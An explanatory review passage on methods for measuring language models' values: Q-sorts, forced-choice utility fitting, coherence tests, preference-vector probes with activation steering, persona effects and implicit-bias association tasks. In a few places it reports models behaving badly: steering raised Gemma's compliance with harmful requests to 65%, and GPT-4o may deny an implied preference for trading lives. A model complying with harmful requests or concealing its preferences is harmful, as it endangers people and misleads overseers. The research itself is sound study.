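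Two measures compare the human map with each model's. The first rotates the human map to fit the model's as closely as possible, then correlates the coordinates. The second correlates the distances between all 9,730 pairs of statements, which needs no rotation. Agreement was low on both measures, at 0.04 to 0.37 for the coordinates and −0.04 to 0.18 for the distances. Because the rotation maximizes the fit, even two unrelated maps of this size would score roughly 0.1 on the coordinates, so several models did no better than chance. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest scores.

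The models' maps are a questionable measure of priorities, however, because they come entirely from differences among repeated runs. A model that reproduced the Empathic Protection sort perfectly every time would have no differences to analyse and would get no score. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did give identical rankings every time, so their scores are undefined. (A model that simply copied out a list in its original order would also be perfectly consistent.)

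A simpler check by Zheng and colleagues is more informative about priorities. They correlated each model's average sort with the human viewpoint it matched best. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities barely resembled any of the human viewpoints. But when the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average sorts correlated with one another at only 0.10 at one temperature and 0.30 at the other. Rankings this inconsistent can't reliably match any human viewpoint closely, so ordering 140 statements in one go may just be a poor way to measure a model's priorities.

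The list of statements also limits the result, since 42 of them are about concern for other people's welfare and justice and none are about humility or the pursuit of novelty. Like a questionnaire, a Q-sort records which principles a model ranks highly when asked, and Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether the rankings predict behaviour.

### From forced choices to utilities

Choosing between two options is easier than ranking 140. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The pairs came from a set of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then tried to assign each outcome a utility, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome.

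Because models don't always give the same answer, each utility is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the invented example, kindness beat honesty in 70% of choices, and Φ(0.52) = 0.70. If the square root equals 1, the mean for kindness is therefore 0.52 above the mean for honesty.

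Some pair of utilities always fits the choices between two values, so testing whether values fit on a single scale requires at least three. Suppose honesty also beats loyalty in 70% of choices. Kindness should then have a utility 1.05 above loyalty's and beat it about 85% of the time. If kindness wins only 60% of the time, the three values don't fit well on a single scale with these variances. If it loses most of the time, the model's preferences form a cycle.

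Mazeika and colleagues found that a utility function fits the choices of more capable models better. If a model chose at random between each pair of options, a quarter of all triples would form cycles, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. These models also chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

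Forced choices can also reveal priorities that a model would deny. Mazeika and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though they note that it may deny this preference when asked outright. They calculated this implied exchange rate by fitting curves to many choices, so it isn't a decision the model made.

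Combining the two orders of each question makes a model that always picks option A look indifferent between the outcomes, even though its answers don't depend on them. Wasson and colleagues found that such averaging can produce a clear ranking of wrongs that none of the separate sets of answers supports.

### Testing coherence with improved options

Utilities that fit one set of choices may not extend to new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this by improving one of the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+, a better version of A, to B. If it prefers B to A+ but also prefers A+ to A, its preferences are circular.

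Ajayi and colleagues took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and made a seven-step ladder from each, with the original in the middle. In one ladder, a person's ten minutes of happiness range from faint contentment to the most intense joy they have ever felt. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. As the steps improve, the model should never become less likely to choose them over the same alternative.

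When models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But when they compared each step with a fixed alternative, their probability of choosing the step rose or held steady all the way up the ladder in only 59.5% of curves on average. In an example on the website for *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 chose between happiness and saving one alligator from death, and became less likely to choose happiness at two of the six steps up the ladder.

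The table shows the percentage of curves that never fell, with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, and it helped the GPT-5.4 models most. Size made no consistent difference. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are.

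However, the measure is stricter than the idea behind it. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and A+ over B 80% of the time. The curve falls, but the model still prefers both to B, so there is no cycle. The utility model of Mazeika and colleagues allows this. If A is 1 above B and the square root in the formula is 1, A wins 84% of the time. If A+ is 1.2 above B but the square root is 2, because the language model's answers about A+ vary more, A+ wins only 73% of the time. A cycle requires the curve to fall from above 50% to below it, and the headline score doesn't distinguish these falls from others.

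The score can also be too high, because a flat curve passes. A model that always saves the alligator, regardless of how much happiness is offered, counts as perfectly consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score, but its average curve is almost flat, and with reasoning only 58% of its curves show a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any model tested. The version of GLM-4.5 without assistant training has the lowest score, 10.1%, although its curves rise almost steadily. Its choice rates came from the model's probabilities instead of counted answers, so even a tiny dip made a curve fail.

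The two studies are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 will usually differ a lot in how much the model prefers them, so cycles should be rare. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together, which exposes small inconsistencies. Together, the results suggest that models have a rough scale of preferences that reliably orders options far apart but not those close together. It may not reliably order two values as close as honesty and kindness are in the invented example.

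Ajayi and colleagues also report that coherence was lowest for religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

### A direction that predicts choices

The directions in earlier sections came from words, sentences or labelled answers. Researchers can also start from a model's choices and look for a direction that predicts them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues did this with Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). They offered each model two tasks at a time, such as a competition mathematics problem and a request for harmful advice, and the model had to choose one and complete it. Choosing a task this way is closer to behaviour than answering a question about states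 of the world.

They fitted a utility for each task from these choices, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. They then ran each task through the model separately and trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activations. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

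Such a probe might only have learned to recognise a task's topic. If a model tends to choose mathematics tasks, a probe that detects mathematics will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues sorted the tasks into 14 topics and tested the probe on each topic in turn after training it on the other 13. The correlations fell only to 0.83 and 0.87. Probes trained on vectors from a separate text encoder, which represent a task's content but not the model's reaction to it, did worse. In an earlier report on Gemma, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a smaller text encoder reached 0.35 on unseen topics, compared with 0.82 for Gemma itself. Gemma without its assistant training reached 0.63, so some of the signal comes from learning to predict text.

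When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, its choices of cheese-related tasks shifted, and the probe's scores shifted with them (a correlation of 0.95). The probe still worked when two preferences conflicted, such as when a model told to love cheese and dislike mathematics considered a mathematics problem about cheese.

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations for one task and subtracted it for the other. Between the strongest negative and strongest positive steering, at 6% of the activations' typical size, the chance of Gemma choosing the steered task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction had no effect. The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points. It took its direction from layer 31, while the later experiment steered at layer 23, where the effect was strongest, which may explain much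 of the difference.

The same kind of steering didn't work on Qwen, so the evidence that the vector drives choices comes only from Gemma. Even in Gemma, the vector may represent more than preference. It also separates true statements from false ones, and steering with it raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Gilg and colleagues add that the vector isn't the only direction that predicts the model's choices.

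### What happens under another persona

A model can play a character whose preferences differ from its usual ones. If the probe had learned only the default assistant's preferences, it should keep predicting those preferences whatever character the model plays. Gilg and colleagues tested this with several characters, including one who enjoys cruelty. This character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, but the predictions of the probe trained on the assistant had a weak positive correlation with them, at 0.24.

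When Gemma played the assistant, its answers that fulfilled harmful requests scored 4.5 points lower on the probe than those that fulfilled harmless ones. When it played the cruel character, they scored 1.2 points higher, though a text encoder given the same conversations still scored them lower. In Qwen, the gap shrank but didn't reverse. Steering Gemma with the assistant's vector moved the choices of all six characters tested, from about 5% to 95% on average.

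This sharing has limits. In the earlier report, the probe's predictions for a sadistic character correlated at −0.16 with that character's preferences. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be sadistic, instead of prompting it, probes did not transfer between that version and the assistant. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas" in its conference abstract, but the revised paper claims only that some information carries over.

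A ranking based on choices therefore applies to a model in a particular role. The preference vector predicts which tasks the model will choose as the default assistant, but even for that role, none of the experiments tests whether it would predict the choice between a kind lie and a hurtful truth.

### Associations and choices in the same model

No published study appears to have compared the words a model associates with moral concepts to the choices it makes between moral values. The closest is *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight models for 21 social stereotypes using both a word association task and a decision task.

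In the word task, unlike in free association, the model gets a list of words and assigns each to one of two groups. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the score as

score = share of one list that fits the stereotype + share of the other list that fits it − 1

In one run, GPT-4 assigned five of seven sciences to "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects to "girl", which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

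The decision task tests for the same stereotypes in a small practical choice. The model writes profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. GPT-4 tended to assign the management workshop to Ben.

Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each task, but not on the same 19. Bias against Asian and Hispanic names appeared only in the decision task, while bias concerning Buddhism and body weight appeared only in the word task. Larger models tended to have more biased associations, but size made no clear difference to decisions. The two measures therefore broadly agree, but a researcher who relied on associations alone would have missed some discrimination and predicted some that didn't occur.

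An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), also tested whether the word scores and the decisions agree from one prompt to the next. The word scores tracked the decisions more closely than embedding bias did. This counts against relying on embeddings alone, but both tasks were in the same prompt. A model that has just written "management – Ben" may choose Ben for the management workshop simply to be consistent with its own text.

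There is also some doubt about what the word task measures. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) argues that the task is better described as indirect than as implicit, because it hides the question but doesn't show that the answer is automatic. A model could recognise the stereotype and fill in the list accordingly.

*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* (2026) ranked values based on model answers to a set of 43,960 questions, each of which gives a model a chance to express two different values. The rankings only sometimes predicted behaviour on other questions. Word associations are further removed from choices than these answers are, so there is little reason to expect them to predict behaviour better.

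A direct test for moral values would need fairly few resources. A researcher could measure the associations of 12 values, including honesty and kindness, in an open model, using each value's cosine with "good" after centring, its position on a moral axis, and its score in a network of the model's free associations. In separate conversations, the researcher would give the model dilemmas for all 66 pairs of values. Using 40 dilemmas per pair, each in both orders, would make 5,280 questions. The dilemmas should avoid the values' names, and people should rate the stakes so that neither side of a pair is consistently more serious. The researcher would then fit a utility for each value to the model's choices, check for cycles, and correlate the utilities with the association scores.

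Testing one model isn't enough, because with 12 values a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. A positive result could also reflect the text that all models learn from, in which people may both praise honesty more and describe people choosing it over other values more often. A stronger test would use many models and check whether those that associate kindness more closely with "good" also choose it more often. The researcher should include word frequency and a separate text encoder as baselines, since either might predict the choices equally well.

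Changing the associations would provide the best evidence. The researcher could train copies of a model on text that links kindness with good things but never shows anybody choosing between kindness and honesty, then repeat the dilemmas. If "kindness" moved closer to "good" and the choices stayed the same, the association would not be driving the choices. Training other copies to choose kindness would test whether choices affect associations. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test with copies trained to prefer a particular word.
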